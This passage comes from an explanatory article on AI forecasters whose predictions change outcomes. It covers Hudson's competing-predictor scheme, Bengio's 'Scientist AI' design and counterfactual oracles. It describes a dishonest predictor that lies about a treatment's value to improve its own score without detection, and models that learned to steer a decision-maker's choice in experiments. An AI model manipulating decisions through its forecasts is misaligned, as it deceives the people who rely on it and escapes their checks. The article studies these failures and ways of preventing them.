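| Dishonest: 90% without extra care, 95% with it | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The dishonest predictor gets the best score, and nobody finds out that it lied, because the hospital never gives the extra care.

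Hudson would use at least two predictors and reward each for doing better than the others. With two, each one's reward is the other's Brier score minus its own. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome improves both scores equally, so neither gains. If both claim that extra care is useless, either can gain by telling the truth. The hospital believes the more hopeful forecast for each option, so it gives the extra care. The honest predictor then has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.72 for its rival, so its reward is 0.56.

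Hudson proves that this competition, with a suitable decision rule, leads the decision-maker to the best action if every predictor knows the true probabilities. Forecasts for rejected actions may still be somewhat inaccurate, since nobody checks them. The decision-maker can improve them by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions, but will then occasionally take a worse one.

The list of actions also has to cover everything people might do because of the forecast. This is realistic for a hospital choosing a treatment, but much less so for a public forecast about a bank, because thousands of depositors make their own decisions.

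Hudson tested the method on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to influence the decision-maker's choice. Their forecasts across all the actions improved early on but then became less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, forecast accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Hudson also retrained models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than a stop-gradient did, while competition between identical forecasts worked about as well as a stop-gradient. There is no comparable test on real decisions.

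### Separating prediction from action

"Scientist AI", a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves the decision about what to publish to a separate program. LawZero, the organisation developing it, describes it as a system that understands the world without preferring one outcome to another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail.

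Before training, developers label each piece of text as an established fact or a record of what someone said. This is meant to teach the predictor to explain people's claims and goals instead of imitating them. They then train the predictor on fixed data, and they may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people read its forecasts. Later outcomes can enter a future version's training data, but only as ordinary observations.

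For a question about the invented bank, the system would work in three steps:

1. The predictor estimates the chance of failure for each figure the system might publish, and for publishing nothing.
2. The separate program looks for a fixed point, which here is 0.6. If there are several, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. If there is none, it can choose the figure that comes closest.
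3. A safety check compares the risk of harm if the system publishes that figure with the risk if it stays silent. Publishing 0.6 raises the chance of failure from 30% to 60%, which multiplies the odds of failure by 3.5. If the designers allow the odds only to double, the system publishes nothing.

To do this, the predictor must be able to predict how people will respond. The safety check also counts withholding a forecast as the cautious choice. That works in the bank example but not in the outbreak example, where withholding the forecast leaves people without a warning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

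The proof gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit depends on how rare such predictors are to begin with and how much training favours them, neither of which can be calculated directly in practice. The proof covers harm that would require many coordinated errors, but not harm from honest mistakes or misuse. The formal test for training without regard to consequences also fails to exclude some kinds of steering. In one example, a predictor that passes the test can't steer a moving number towards a target on one side of zero, but it can still steer it back to zero.

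The 2026 paper includes no experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test the main parts of the system. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that even a trustworthy predictor would need independent checks and controls.

### When influence is the purpose

People often publish forecasts to change what happens. A health warning succeeds if people take precautions and stay well, so removing its influence would defeat its purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, since the people asking want to prevent them.

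In the invented bank and outbreak cases, the accurate public forecast was 0.6. A counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if no forecast were published, would do less harm in both cases by publishing 0.3 for the bank and 0.9 for the outbreak. These numbers would mislead readers who didn't know what they described, but once readers know, they may respond differently.

When any of several forecasts would come true if published, the forecaster should say so and explain the choice between them. In the bank-run example, the forecaster would publish 10%, the less harmful figure, and admit that 90% would also have come true. The European Central Bank did something similar in 2012, when it openly tried to replace investors' fear of a euro break-up with confidence.

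Choosing the least harmful forecast is reasonable when almost everyone agrees on what counts as harm. But in the hypothetical election where forecasts of 46% and 54% would both come true, a pollster who chose between them would be choosing the winner. The pollster could publish both figures with an explanation, or publish neither, but should not leave the choice to a hidden rule.
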